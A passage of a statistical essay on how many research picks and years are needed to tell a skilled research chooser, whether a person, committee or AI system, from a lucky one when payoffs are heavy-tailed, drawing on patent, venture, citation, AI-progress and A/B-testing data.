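# How many research choices and how many years it takes to tell a better chooser from a lucky one

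## What separates a better chooser from a lucky one

Choosing what to work on is a large part of research. A scientist picks the next problem, a committee picks among grant proposals, and some AI systems now propose research directions of their own. A chooser is any person, committee or AI system that selects which research projects to pursue. Some choosers may well be better than others, but it is hard to tell from their past choices because most projects yield little and a few yield an enormous amount. A chooser's whole record can therefore depend on one or two projects, which may have gone well by chance. We can use statistics to estimate, at least roughly, how many choices and how many years it takes to tell skill from luck.

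Suppose two choosers have each made 20 picks, where each pick is one project. One has had a breakthrough, meaning a project whose payoff passes a high threshold set in advance, and the other has had none. How strongly does this suggest that the first is the better chooser?

Very little separates a better chooser from a lucky one. Suppose chooser A finds a breakthrough in 1% of picks and chooser B in 2%. After 20 picks each, B leads 28% of the time and A leads 13% of the time. They tie the other 59% of the time, nearly always with no breakthroughs. B finds no breakthrough 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

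In practice, observers know choosers' records but not their rates, and a record of one breakthrough against none gives no reason to believe the rates differ. The chance that one chooser ends with exactly one breakthrough and the other with none is 33.3% if both have a rate of 1.5%, and also 33.3% if one has a rate of 1% and the other 2%. An observer who already knew that the two choosers had rates of 1% and 2%, but not which had which, could infer from this record odds of about 2 to 1 that the successful chooser is the better one. That inference assumes the rates differ, which is the point in question.

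A record of 20 picks also gives a poor estimate of a chooser's success rate. The observed rate can only be a multiple of 5%, so a chooser with one breakthrough appears to succeed 5% of the time, which is two and a half times B's true rate and five times A's.

### What counts as choosing better

A better chooser makes picks with a higher expected payoff, given the same opportunities and resources. A project's payoff is the value it eventually yields, however one measures it, and the expected payoff is the average over a very long run of picks. B is better than A in this sense if breakthroughs carry nearly all the value and B's breakthroughs are at least as large as A's on average.

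The clause about opportunities and resources matters because someone who chooses no better than average can still build a good record by carrying projects out unusually well or by having better projects to choose from. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of selection, execution and opportunity in venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. In *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) asked investors about finding deals, selecting among them and helping the companies afterwards. The investors said that all three create value and rated selection the most important.

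A long record of success may reflect better access rather than better choices. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, found that early success in venture capital does persist, but that firms have no lasting ability to choose the right places and times to invest. The pattern fits better with firms seeing better deals after early wins. *The Persistent Effect of Early Success* (2017) adds that founders and fellow investors will often accept worse terms to work with such a firm, which can sustain a gap in results for a long time even if no firm is better at spotting promising ventures. The same could happen in science, where a famous laboratory attracts the strongest students and hears of new results first. Even if the laboratory kept succeeding, its record would be weak evidence of how well anyone there chooses research.

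The wider literature tends to define skill more loosely. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) defines skill as any mix of stable, intrinsic attributes, and luck as the randomness independent of them. That works well for predicting who will succeed, but it doesn't separate good choosing from good execution. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, compared the publication records of about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions across two consecutive five-year periods. The number of papers a researcher published was quite stable from one period to the next, citations per paper were much less so, and even a strong past record only weakly predicted exceptional contributions. Publication records therefore contain some information about people, but a ranking by publications and citations can't show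 how much of it concerns their choice of problems.

### Significance, power and the standard formula

The usual test for a difference starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two choosers have the same expected payoff. The significance level is the probability of finding a difference when none exists, and power is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give 5% as a conventional significance level and 80% as a conventional power, and every calculation below uses those values. The tests are two-sided, so a surprisingly large lead by either chooser counts against the null hypothesis.

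These are somewhat arbitrary conventions. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace the 80% to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. A funder who must back one of two people tomorrow might weigh the errors differently, and could sensibly lean towards the one with the breakthrough even if the evidence is far too weak to claim publicly that this person chooses better.

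Twenty picks each are too few to show that B is a better chooser than A. If the 40 picks contain a single breakthrough, it tells us little, because one of the two had to have it. If they contain four and the choosers are equally good, all four will belong to the same chooser 10.6% of the time, which is not rare enough to count as evidence of a difference. With five, the figure drops to 4.7%, which is. So B would need at least five breakthroughs to A's none. If B's true rate is 2% and A's is 1%, that happens roughly once in 30,000 tries, so the test has practically no power to detect that B is twice as good.

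The number of picks needed depends on the effect size, which is the difference between the choosers relative to the spread of payoffs. The standard formula for comparing average payoffs has a short derivation, in which σ is the standard deviation of payoffs, Δ is the true difference in expected payoff, and n is the number of picks per chooser.

- The average of n payoffs strays from its true value by a typical amount of σ/√n. The difference between two such averages strays by more, σ√(2/n), which is its standard error.
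- To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
- To get past that line 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so 2.80 in all.

Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

**n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²**

Lehr (1992) rounded the 15.7 up to 16 in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* so that people could do the sum in their heads. If the better chooser's picks are worth half a standard deviation more on average, each chooser needs 63 picks. If the difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, each needs about 390. Halving the difference quadruples the number of picks because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

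A scientist who starts two projects a year needs more than 31 years to reach 63 projects. A committee that funds 100 projects a year reaches 390 in about four years. Even without complications, an institution can therefore test for a difference in skill that is too small to detect over any individual's career.

How large a difference to plan for is partly a question of values. Naqvi and colleagues recommend the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They warn against using effect sizes from earlier published results, because small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate them. That warning is quite relevant to choosers, since people usually notice them because something they picked went well.

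*The Fair Reward Problem* (2019) models a record that grows through a steady contribution from skill and a random one from luck. The contribution from skill grows in proportion to time, while the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of time. Luck therefore dominates at first, and skill overtakes it after (σ/μ)² years, where μ is the yearly contribution of skill and σ is the yearly spread due to luck. If σ is ten times μ, that takes a century. The sample-size formula contains the same squared ratio but multiplies it by 15.7, because a signal that only equals the noise is weak evidence and because comparing two choosers includes the noise in both their records.

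### Where the formula fails

The formula holds when payoffs have a finite variance, picks are independent of one another, and the payoffs are already known, but research fits none of these conditions well.

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, causes no trouble for familiar quantities, because their extreme values are rare. *Economic Networks* (2022), a textbook, gives a probability of about 0.0014 that a value from a normal distribution, the bell curve, is more than three standard deviations above the mean. When payoffs are heavy-tailed, extreme values are common enough to dominate the total. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Citations, company sizes and personal wealth are all heavy-tailed, and the argument over research payoffs is mostly about how heavy the tail is.

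Two families of heavy-tailed distribution come up often. A payoff is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which happens when many independent factors multiply together. The standard deviation of that logarithm, called the log-spread, determines how unequal the payoffs are. At a log-spread of 2, the average project is worth 7.4 times the median one, and 84% of projects fall below the average. In a power law, the chance of exceeding a value x is proportional to x^−α, where α is the tail index. Doubling x cuts that chance to a quarter when α is 2 but only to a half when α is 1, so a lower index means a heavier tail.

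The formula requires a finite σ. A lognormal payoff always has one, though it may be very large. Even then, the normal approximation behind the 15.7 can be poor. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) gives cases in which sums of lognormal values do not follow the normal curve, and *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) shows averages of fat-tailed quantities still settling slowly after 1,000 observations. A power law with an index of 2 or below has infinite variance, so the formula gives no answer. A standard deviation can still be calculated from a finite record, but it keeps jumping upwards as larger payoffs arrive, and so does the number of picks the formula gives.

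At an index of 1 or below, the mean is also infinite. *Theory of Financial Risk* explains that below 1 the largest single value is comparable to the entire sum. We could then no longer define a better chooser as one with a higher expected payoff, because if both expectations were infinite, neither would be higher. Real payoffs presumably have some ceiling, so the definition still works, but averages may take longer than any career to settle.

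Picks are not independent, because they share risks. A chooser who backs 20 projects that all rely on one new instrument has made something closer to a single bet. Naqvi and colleagues give the standard correction for grouped observations, which multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation within the group. For picks made in batches of 20, a correlation of just 0.05 multiplies the required number by 1.95, raising it from 63 picks to 123. A shock that hits both choosers equally does less harm, because subtracting one chooser's average from the other's cancels it.

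Finance again has a worked case. Private equity firms, which buy companies and later sell them, run funds whose lives overlap, so results from one fund partly repeat those of the next. Korteweg and Sorensen (2017), in *Skill and luck in private equity performance*, removed this spurious persistence and still found a gap of 7 to 8 percentage points a year between the expected returns of the top and bottom quarters of firms. That is a large difference, and yet individual results are so noisy that investors struggle to tell which firms are the good ones. In an earlier draft, Korteweg and Sorensen (2015) wrote that an investor relying on past performance alone would need "an excessive number of funds". Lasting differences between firms can be large and still be nearly useless for identifying any particular firm. (The gap also covers access to deals and the running of companies, so it is an upper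 bound of sorts on what choosing contributes.)

The formula counts only picks whose payoffs are known, and a research project may take many years to show what it was worth. The follow-up, the time between making the picks and learning their payoffs, adds to the time it takes to make them. A committee that made 390 picks in the past four years therefore has hardly any data the formula can use.

Delay is a particular problem for claims that an AI model chooses research directions better than people do, because its choices can't be checked quickly and newer models may replace it long before the results are known. Researchers have therefore turned to things they can measure sooner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments once the problem is fixed, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores models' judgments of research proposals by their agreement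 with experienced researchers. Such agreement can substitute for results only where the researchers agree with one another, and *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found no consistent agreement among its human graders about which political science questions were better.

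## How unequal the payoffs of research are

The fullest figures on what inventions earn are about 25 years old. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) covers eight data sets on what owners earned from patents, university licences, start-ups and new drugs. In all eight, a small minority of projects made most of the money. The top tenth's share ranged from 48% for drugs released in the early 1980s to 93% for inventions licensed out by six American universities.

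The table gives their shares and tail indices. The log-spreads are calculations from the shares, by a method that follows further down.

| Data set | Projects | Top tenth's share | Matching log-spread | Tail index | Projects in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 2.5 | 0.87 | 81 |
| US patents | 222 | 81–85% | 2.2–2.3 | 0.43 | 63 |
| Harvard licences | 118 | 84% | 2.3 | 0.71 | 30 |
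| Six universities' licences, 1991–94 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 2.7–2.8 | 0.61–0.65 | 153–233 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 1.6 | 0.97 | 136 |
| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 285 |
| Newly listed technology companies | 110 | 62% | 1.6 | 0.82 | 13 |
| Drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.4 | 1.22 | 23 |
| Drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.2 | 1.36 | 17 |

These projects had all survived some selection. Owners had renewed the patents until they expired in 1995, the drugs had reached the market, and the universities had found licensees. Including the failures would make the payoffs more unequal. If one drug candidate in ten reaches the market and the other nine earn nothing, the top tenth of candidates earns everything, even if the marketed drugs all earn the same amount. The estimated share earned by the top drugs is probably too low even among marketed drugs, because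 the estimates assume the same profit margin on each drug and the best sellers plausibly had higher margins. All the figures count only what owners earned and leave out what an invention was worth to everyone else, which for basic research may be most of its value.

In the stock-market data, an investor's record can depend heavily on a few picks. Scherer and colleagues calculated what $1,000 invested in each of 110 young technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986 would have been worth by the end of 1995. The total was $534,580, slightly more than the $501,908 the same money would have earned in the NASDAQ index. Three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) accounted for $207,675 of it. The other 107 averaged $3,055 each, a third less than the index's $4,563. An investor with the same judgment who happened to miss those three would have looked like a poor chooser.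 Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, concluded that governments should not judge a research programme by its many failures, since the few big successes are what count.

The successful projects must differ greatly in value, because failures alone can't produce shares this high. Scherer and colleagues cite the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that about 27% of projects at 16 companies succeeded technically, reached the market and then earned an adequate return. If those projects were all worth the same and the rest were worth nothing, the top tenth of projects would hold about 37% of the value, which is less than in any of the eight data sets.

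Random growth can produce such differences. If a company's value changes by a random factor each month, the values of many such companies become lognormal. Share prices in the stock-market sample behaved roughly like this, and the payoffs grew more unequal over time, with the tail index of the 13 most valuable companies falling from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995. Companies that started with identical prospects could have ended up this far apart, which is a good reason not to treat the size of a win as a measure of the judgment behind it.

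### From shares to log-spreads

If payoffs are lognormal, the top tenth's share of the total value depends only on the log-spread, σ. The logarithms of the payoffs follow a bell curve, and the top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. Weighting each project by its value moves the curve up by σ standard deviations. The top tenth's share is therefore the area under a standard bell curve to the left of σ − 1.28.

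That area is 48% when σ is 1.23 and 93% when σ is 2.76, so the eight data sets correspond to log-spreads from about 1.2 to 2.8. At 1.2 the average project is worth twice as much as the median one, and at 2.8 it is worth 50 times as much. The number of picks needed to compare two choosers' averages varies far more across this range than the ratio of average to median does.

The match doesn't test whether payoffs are lognormal. With the right log-spread, a lognormal can fit any share above a tenth. Where Scherer and colleagues had only grouped data, they also assumed a lognormal to estimate the share.

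### Lognormal or power law

All the tail indices in the table except the two for drugs are below 1. If payoffs with such an index followed a pure power law, their mean would be infinite and the average of a growing record would never settle. At an index of 0.65, roughly that of the six universities, making a record ten times as long would typically multiply its average by about 3.5, and making it a hundred times as long would multiply it by about 12. If payoffs were lognormal instead, their mean would be finite and the average would eventually settle.

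Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal usually fitted best. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of projects above a given value falls along a straight line if payoffs follow a power law, and along a downward-bending curve if they are lognormal. Where they had individual observations, the data followed a downward-bending curve. Their tail indices come from fitting straight lines to only the most valuable projects in each sample, and a lognormal curve is nearly straight over such a short range.

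For example, a lognormal with a log-spread of 2.5, which matches the German patents, has a slope corresponding to an index of 0.70 at the edge of the top tenth, 1.07 at the edge of the top hundredth and 1.35 at the edge of the top thousandth. This lognormal has a finite mean, yet it would give about the same estimate as the 0.87 found from the top 81 patents.

The tails also contain few projects. A common approximation for the standard error of an index fitted in this way is α × √(2/k), where k is the number of projects in the tail. For the 17 drugs behind the estimate of 1.36, the 95% range is about 0.4 to 2.3. For the German patents it is 0.6 to 1.1. Both ranges include 1, so we can't tell from either whether the mean is finite. The universities' figures are more precise and stay below 1, but their "tails" include about half of each sample, and a lognormal looks heavier-tailed the further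 down the ranking the fit starts.

On this evidence, a lognormal is the better working assumption for payoffs in money. The choice of distribution matters less for a short record, because averages over a few dozen picks would be erratic either way.

Researchers have not settled the same argument about citations. According to the summary in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), a test of how well language models judge papers, a lognormal often fits better for the social sciences, engineering and papers at least three years old. A "hooked" power law, which bends at low counts and allows for papers with no citations, often fits better for the natural and life sciences and for recent papers. The paper adds that a good fit is not evidence about the process that produced the data.

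A good fit may not show which distribution the data follow. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) fits power laws to citations in several areas of AI and reports an R-squared of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit. A power law fitted to lognormal data could easily have a similar R-squared.

The inequality also depends on when it is measured. *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) finds that the spread of log citations grows roughly as time to the power 0.13, so it is about a third larger after ten years than after one. As with the share prices, a log-spread means little unless the length of follow-up is stated.

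### What citations and patents add

Recent citation figures fall within the range of the money figures. In *StatCite* (2026), a collection of articles in statistics and data science, the top 20% of articles receive about 80% of the citations, which matches a log-spread of about 1.7. Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Normalized fractional Hirsch Index and Modified Pareto Law*, found that among 95 Nobel laureates, about 14% of a laureate's papers typically receive about 86% of the citations, which matches a log-spread of about 2.2. This second figure is especially relevant here because it compares papers by the same person.

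Selection by experts doesn't remove the inequality either. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) examines papers accepted by ten major computer science conferences in 2017 and finds long tails at every conference four years later. The reviewers could have raised the average a great deal and still accepted a very unequal set of papers, so this doesn't show that they chose badly.

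Citations measure attention from other authors, which is only part of what research is worth. *StatCite* counts only citations from other articles in its own collection, so a statistical method that biologists use widely may get little credit. Four years is also too short to judge work that takes a decade to catch on.

The CD index, a popular way to look for breakthrough patents using citations, scores a patent as disruptive if later patents cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. According to *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026), 53% of patents with the maximum score have been cited only once, and another 23% only twice. A chooser with several "breakthroughs" on this measure may therefore have picked patents that hardly anyone used. Weighting the index by citations gives more credit to widely used patents, but it also magnifies small differences in the index among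 the most cited ones.

### Large advances in AI

The AI evidence concerns a different kind of payoff, which is how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct which ideas produced these gains in training language models between 2012 and 2023. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times.

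Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design used in today's language models, contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7. All other changes in the estimate together contributed a factor of 2.6.

Gains of this kind multiply, so it makes sense to measure their shares on a logarithmic scale, but the 88% is then not comparable with the shares of money above. The reconstruction also leaves out the many ideas that came to nothing, and it extrapolates from very small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in how the two designs improve with more computing a quarter larger or smaller, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the same two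 changes still accounted for most of it.

The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain over LSTMs of only 7.9 times, even with all the other improvements they tested included. Their fitted curves imply that the advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computing budget rises tenfold. A small early trial would have shown a useful improvement but badly understated its value at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) likewise describes many past improvements as helping more at larger scale. Scoring choosers by small early trials therefore risks undervaluing the pick that matters most.

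Researchers still disagree about how concentrated AI progress has been. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of recipes and data collections from 2019 to 2025. They attributed a 12-fold gain to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better recipes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han start in 2019 with a recipe that already used a Transformer, and they tune the balance between model size and data separately for each combination, so their comparison leaves out both of the big changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the choice of training data. If the data improved through many modest steps, progress was less concentrated than the 88% suggests. The research group Epoch AI considers both explanations plausible in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*.

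### Spotting a success and spotting a chooser

Internet companies test ideas with A/B tests, which show a change to some users and compare them with the rest. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 of these tests at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Most changes did almost nothing. Measured effects on the rate of successful searches had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest effect was 1.525%, about 24 times as big. After allowing for measurement noise, the paper estimated a tail index of 1.15 for the quality of ideas. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019) later estimated 1.31. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter article about the research, attributes 74.8% of past gains to the top 2% of ideas.

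With a tail this heavy, it can be best to test many ideas on relatively few users each, even though every test then has low power. Most of the value lies in outliers, which even a noisy test can detect. The 1.525% effect was about 50 times the average standard error. With a hundredth of the users, the standard error would be ten times larger, but an effect of that size would still be about five standard errors from zero.

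Azevedo and colleagues give a short argument for where the balance lies:

- A test on n users has a standard error proportional to 1/√n, so it can reliably find only ideas whose effects exceed some multiple of 1/√n.
- If the quality of ideas follows a power law with index α, the expected value of what the test finds is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).
- At an index of 1.15, doubling the users in a test adds only about 5% to its value. Using those extra users to test a second idea nearly doubles the total.
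- At an index of 4, doubling the users multiplies the value by 2.8, so it is better to concentrate on fewer ideas. The dividing line is an index of 3.

They estimated that running 20% more tests, each with fewer users, would raise Bing's expected gains by about 18%.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) finds that running many small tests can be the best strategy even if the quality of ideas follows a bell curve rather than a heavy-tailed distribution, provided that extra tests cost nothing and there are plenty of ideas to try. But the tests shouldn't be too small. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, show that in the bell-curve case the first few users usually add almost nothing to a test's value.

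The Bing results may not carry over to research. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating them, and two long-run measures of how much people used Bing gave indices of around 4, above the dividing line. The strategy also depends on a small test revealing the outlier, and a small test would have only partly revealed the Transformer as one.

Even where small tests work well, it is much easier to use them to identify good ideas than good choosers. Bing's engineers found it very hard to predict which ideas would succeed, although they could use tests to pick out the big winners afterwards. Testing an idea on more users reduces the noise in measuring its payoff. But a chooser's record also depends on luck in which picks turn out to be exceptional, and measuring the payoffs more precisely doesn't reduce that luck.

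Suppose again that chooser A finds breakthroughs in 1% of picks and chooser B in 2%. Over 100 picks, A has a 63% chance of finding at least one breakthrough and B has an 87% chance. If we knew only that one of them had made 100 picks and found at least one breakthrough, the odds that it was B would be only about 1.4 to 1, even with no doubt that the breakthrough was real.

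## Why comparing average payoffs takes so many choices

The most direct way to compare two choosers is by the average payoff of their picks. The number of picks this takes depends mostly on the standard deviation of payoffs divided by their mean. Najmi, in *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, calls observations "information-poor" when this ratio is large, because each one adds little to an estimate of the mean. The ratio is 0.047 for the heights of American women and 4.36 for whether a visit to a news site produces a comment, if 5% of visits do. For research payoffs it can be about 45.

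### Lognormal payoffs

If payoffs are lognormal with median m and log-spread σ, the ratio depends only on σ:

- The mean payoff is m × exp(σ²/2).
- The mean of the squared payoffs is m² × exp(2σ²).
- The variance is the second quantity minus the square of the first. Dividing it by the squared mean leaves exp(σ²) − 1, which is the square of the ratio.

Now suppose chooser B doubles every payoff, so that B gets twice whatever A would have got. B's expected payoff is then twice A's, and so is B's standard deviation. The variance of the difference between their averages is therefore (1 + 4) times A's variance divided by n. For 80% power, the difference in expected payoff must equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

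**n = 39.2 × (exp(σ²) − 1)**

Najmi's version of the formula assumes that both groups have the same spread. For a chooser who doubles everything, that would give too low a number, 15.7 instead of 39.2.

| Log-spread | Data with about this log-spread | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Picks per chooser | Years at 100 picks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1.3 | 67 | 0.7 |
| 1.23 | Drugs, 1980–84 | 1.9 | 140 | 1.4 |
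| 1.7 | Citations in statistics | 4.1 | 670 | 6.7 |
| 2 | | 7.3 | 2,100 | 21 |
| 2.2 | Citations of a Nobel laureate's papers | 11 | 4,900 | 49 |
| 2.5 | German patents | 23 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 2.76 | Six universities' licences | 45 | 80,000 | 800 |
| 3 | | 90 | 318,000 | 3,200 |

A scientist who starts two projects a year would need 34 years even at a log-spread of 1, and about 1,000 years at 2. Follow-up would add to these times and to those in the table.

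The number of picks needed rises so fast because the log-spread, σ, is squared in an exponent. At a log-spread of 2.5, adding 0.1 raises the number of picks by two-thirds. This makes it hard to plan a test, since nobody knows the log-spread of research payoffs that precisely. Even the narrow range of estimates for the six universities' licences gives anywhere from about 45,000 to about 80,000 picks.

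Doubling every payoff is also a very large improvement. If B's payoffs were only 20% higher, each chooser would need about 26,000 picks at a log-spread of 2. Bigger improvements reduce this number only so far, because B's spread grows along with B's mean. The formula would give about 520 picks if B multiplied every payoff by ten, and still about 420 if B multiplied every payoff by a thousand. A thousandfold difference would be obvious from a handful of projects, so comparing averages wastes much of the information in payoffs like these.

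### How far to trust these numbers

The formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which has a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of zero. *How Much Data Do You Need?* gives the skewness of a lognormal average, which is 0.8 for 67 picks at a log-spread of 1, 9 for 2,100 picks at a log-spread of 2, and about 325 for 80,000 picks at a log-spread of 2.76. The figures in the table are therefore only rough orders of magnitude for log-spreads of about 2 or more.

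The formula's counts are probably too high. At a log-spread of 2, the top 2.3% of picks carry half the total value, but half of the mean squared payoff comes from the top 1 in 32,000. Most records of 2,100 picks contain nothing that extreme, so the payoffs in them look less spread out than they are. The t-test, the usual test for a difference in averages, estimates the spread from the record itself, so it tends to reach significance sooner than the formula predicts. A rough calculation that allows for this gives about 700 picks at a log-spread of 2 and perhaps 20,000 at 3, which is still far more than any scientist will make.

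### Power-law payoffs

The formula fails when the tail index α is 2 or below, but the generalized central limit theorem still describes how averages behave.

In n picks, the largest payoff is typically about n^(1/α) times the smallest possible one, because each pick has a 1/n chance of exceeding that level. The ordinary ups and downs of many picks add up to an amount proportional to √n. If α is above 2, √n grows faster than the largest payoff, so no single pick matters much in the long run and the total approaches a bell curve. If α is below 2, the largest payoff grows faster than √n and dominates the error in the total, which then approaches a heavy-tailed curve called a stable distribution.

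Dividing by n gives the error of the average. For an index between 1 and 2, it shrinks as n^(−(1 − 1/α)). To halve the error, one needs 2^(α/(α−1)) times as much data:

- with thin tails, 4 times as much;
- at an index of 1.5, 8 times as much;
- at an index of 1.25, 32 times as much;
- at an index of 1.16, about 150 times as much.

An index of 1.16 corresponds to the familiar 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of projects carry four-fifths of the value.

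In the bell-curve calculation above, a doubling becomes detectable once the typical error in each chooser's average falls to about 13%. At these rates, reaching that accuracy under a pure power law takes about 600 picks at an index of 1.5, 80,000 at 1.25 and 26 million at 1.16. These aren't exact statistical power calculations, because the errors are lopsided, but the number of picks needed quickly becomes impractical as the index approaches 1. At 1 or below, where most of the indices fitted to research payoffs lie, the average never settles on a fixed value.

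Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) proved in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that no method of estimating the average payoff can beat this rate across all distributions with tails this heavy. Their proof uses payoffs that are zero except for a rare jackpot. If the jackpot comes up about once in n picks, many records of n picks won't contain it, and no calculation on those records can recover its size.

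Some methods match the rate and protect much better against very large errors. One splits the payoffs into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) gives the same rate for a truncated average, which limits the influence of extreme values.

The proof concerns the worst case, so someone who knows the shape of the tail may need fewer choices. As Müller (2020) notes in *A More Robust t-Test*, the plain average is not the most efficient estimate when the tail resembles a power law. Someone who was sure of a pure power law could estimate its index from all the payoffs and use that to calculate the mean. But a short record contains few extreme payoffs, so it gives only weak evidence of the tail's shape.

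### Taleb's kappa, with a correction

The tail index describes what happens in very long records. The statistician Nassim Taleb proposed a measure called kappa (κ) in *How Much Data Do You Need?* to describe records of ordinary length. Let M(n) be the average distance between the total of n payoffs and its expected value. Kappa is the number that satisfies

**M(n) = M(1) × n^(1/(2−κ))**

For a bell curve, M(n) grows as √n and kappa is 0. If M(n) grew in proportion to n, kappa would be 1 and averaging more picks would not reduce the error. For stable distributions with an index α between 1 and 2, kappa is exactly 2 − α. For most other distributions, it changes slowly as the record gets longer. For example, with a power law of index 3, kappa is 0.32 over 30 picks and 0.28 over 100. Taleb treats anything above 0.15 as a sign that the bell-curve approximation is unreliable.

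The finite variance of a lognormal helps little in practice. By Taleb's approximate formula, lognormal payoffs with a log-spread of 2 have a kappa of about 0.73 over 100 picks. That is between the values for power laws with indices of 1.25 and 1.5, both of which have infinite variance. Averaging 100 of these lognormal payoffs reduces the typical error to 38% of the error for one pick, compared with 10% for a bell curve.

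The sample sizes that Taleb derives from kappa are wrong, however. He wants to know how many heavy-tailed observations give an average as accurate as n_g observations from a bell curve, when single observations are equally noisy in both cases. By his own definition, the error of a heavy-tailed average shrinks as n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)), while the error of a bell-curve average shrinks as n_g^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives

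**n = n_g^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ)))**

The paper instead prints n_g^(1/(1−κ)), which is always larger when kappa is between 0 and 1. We can check both formulas on a stable distribution with an index of 1.5. Its kappa is 0.5 and its error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so matching the accuracy of 30 bell-curve observations takes 30^1.5, or about 164 observations. The corrected formula also gives 164, but the printed one gives 900.

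| Distribution | Printed number to match 30 bell-curve observations | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t, index 3 (symmetric, with heavy tails) | 120 | about 45 |
| Power law, index 3 | 543 | about 60 to 70 |
| "80/20" power law, index about 1.14 | over a billion | about a million |

Taleb (2020) repeats the formula and its numbers in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. His broader argument still holds after the correction. A power law with an index of 3 has a finite variance but still needs about twice as many observations as a bell curve. Needing a million observations to match 30 from a bell curve would be unworkable for research.

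### Records with no extreme payoff

The t-test uses the same record to estimate both the average payoff and its standard error. When a record happens to contain no extreme payoff, both estimates come out too low, and the low standard error makes the average look more precise than it is.

Müller's paper gives a formula for how far a record's average falls short of the true mean when every payoff in the record lies below some level. The expected shortfall is the odds of a pick exceeding that level, multiplied by how far such picks exceed the true mean on average.

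Suppose payoffs are lognormal with a log-spread of 2 and are measured in units of the median payoff. The true mean is 7.4 and the true standard deviation is 54. About 37% of records of 100 picks contain nothing from the top 1% of payoffs. In those records, the average is typically about 4.7 and the standard deviation about 11, a fifth of its true size. The usual 95% interval for the mean runs from about 2.5 to 6.8, which excludes the true mean of 7.4.

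With power laws, even more of the mean can be missing. Part of the mean comes from payoffs larger than any yet seen, and Taleb calls this the "hidden" part. After 100 picks from a pure power law, it averages 19% of the mean if the index α is 1.5, and half if α is 1.16. It shrinks with the number of picks n as n^(−(1 − 1/α)), the same slow rate as the error of the average.

A small pilot study therefore can't show how large the full study should be. In a record of n picks with no negative payoffs, the standard deviation can't exceed √n times the average, a limit it reaches only if one pick has all the value. So in a pilot of 20 picks, the ratio of standard deviation to average can't exceed about 4.5, even if the true ratio is 45. With the pilot's ratio, the formula for a doubling gives at most about 785 picks per chooser, instead of the roughly 80,000 it gives with the true ratio.

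No purely statistical method removes this problem. Müller cites a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage that no sample is large enough to learn a mean if we assume only that the mean and variance exist, because there could always be a jackpot too rare to have appeared yet. We also have to assume something about the unobserved part of the distribution, such as a known ceiling on payoffs or a particular shape for the tail.

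### False alarms in the t-test

Müller measured how often a t-test at the 5% level raises a false alarm when the data are skewed. Each test compared the average of one sample with a fixed value, the true mean, which is like checking a chooser against a known benchmark.

| Payoffs | 50 observations | 100 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
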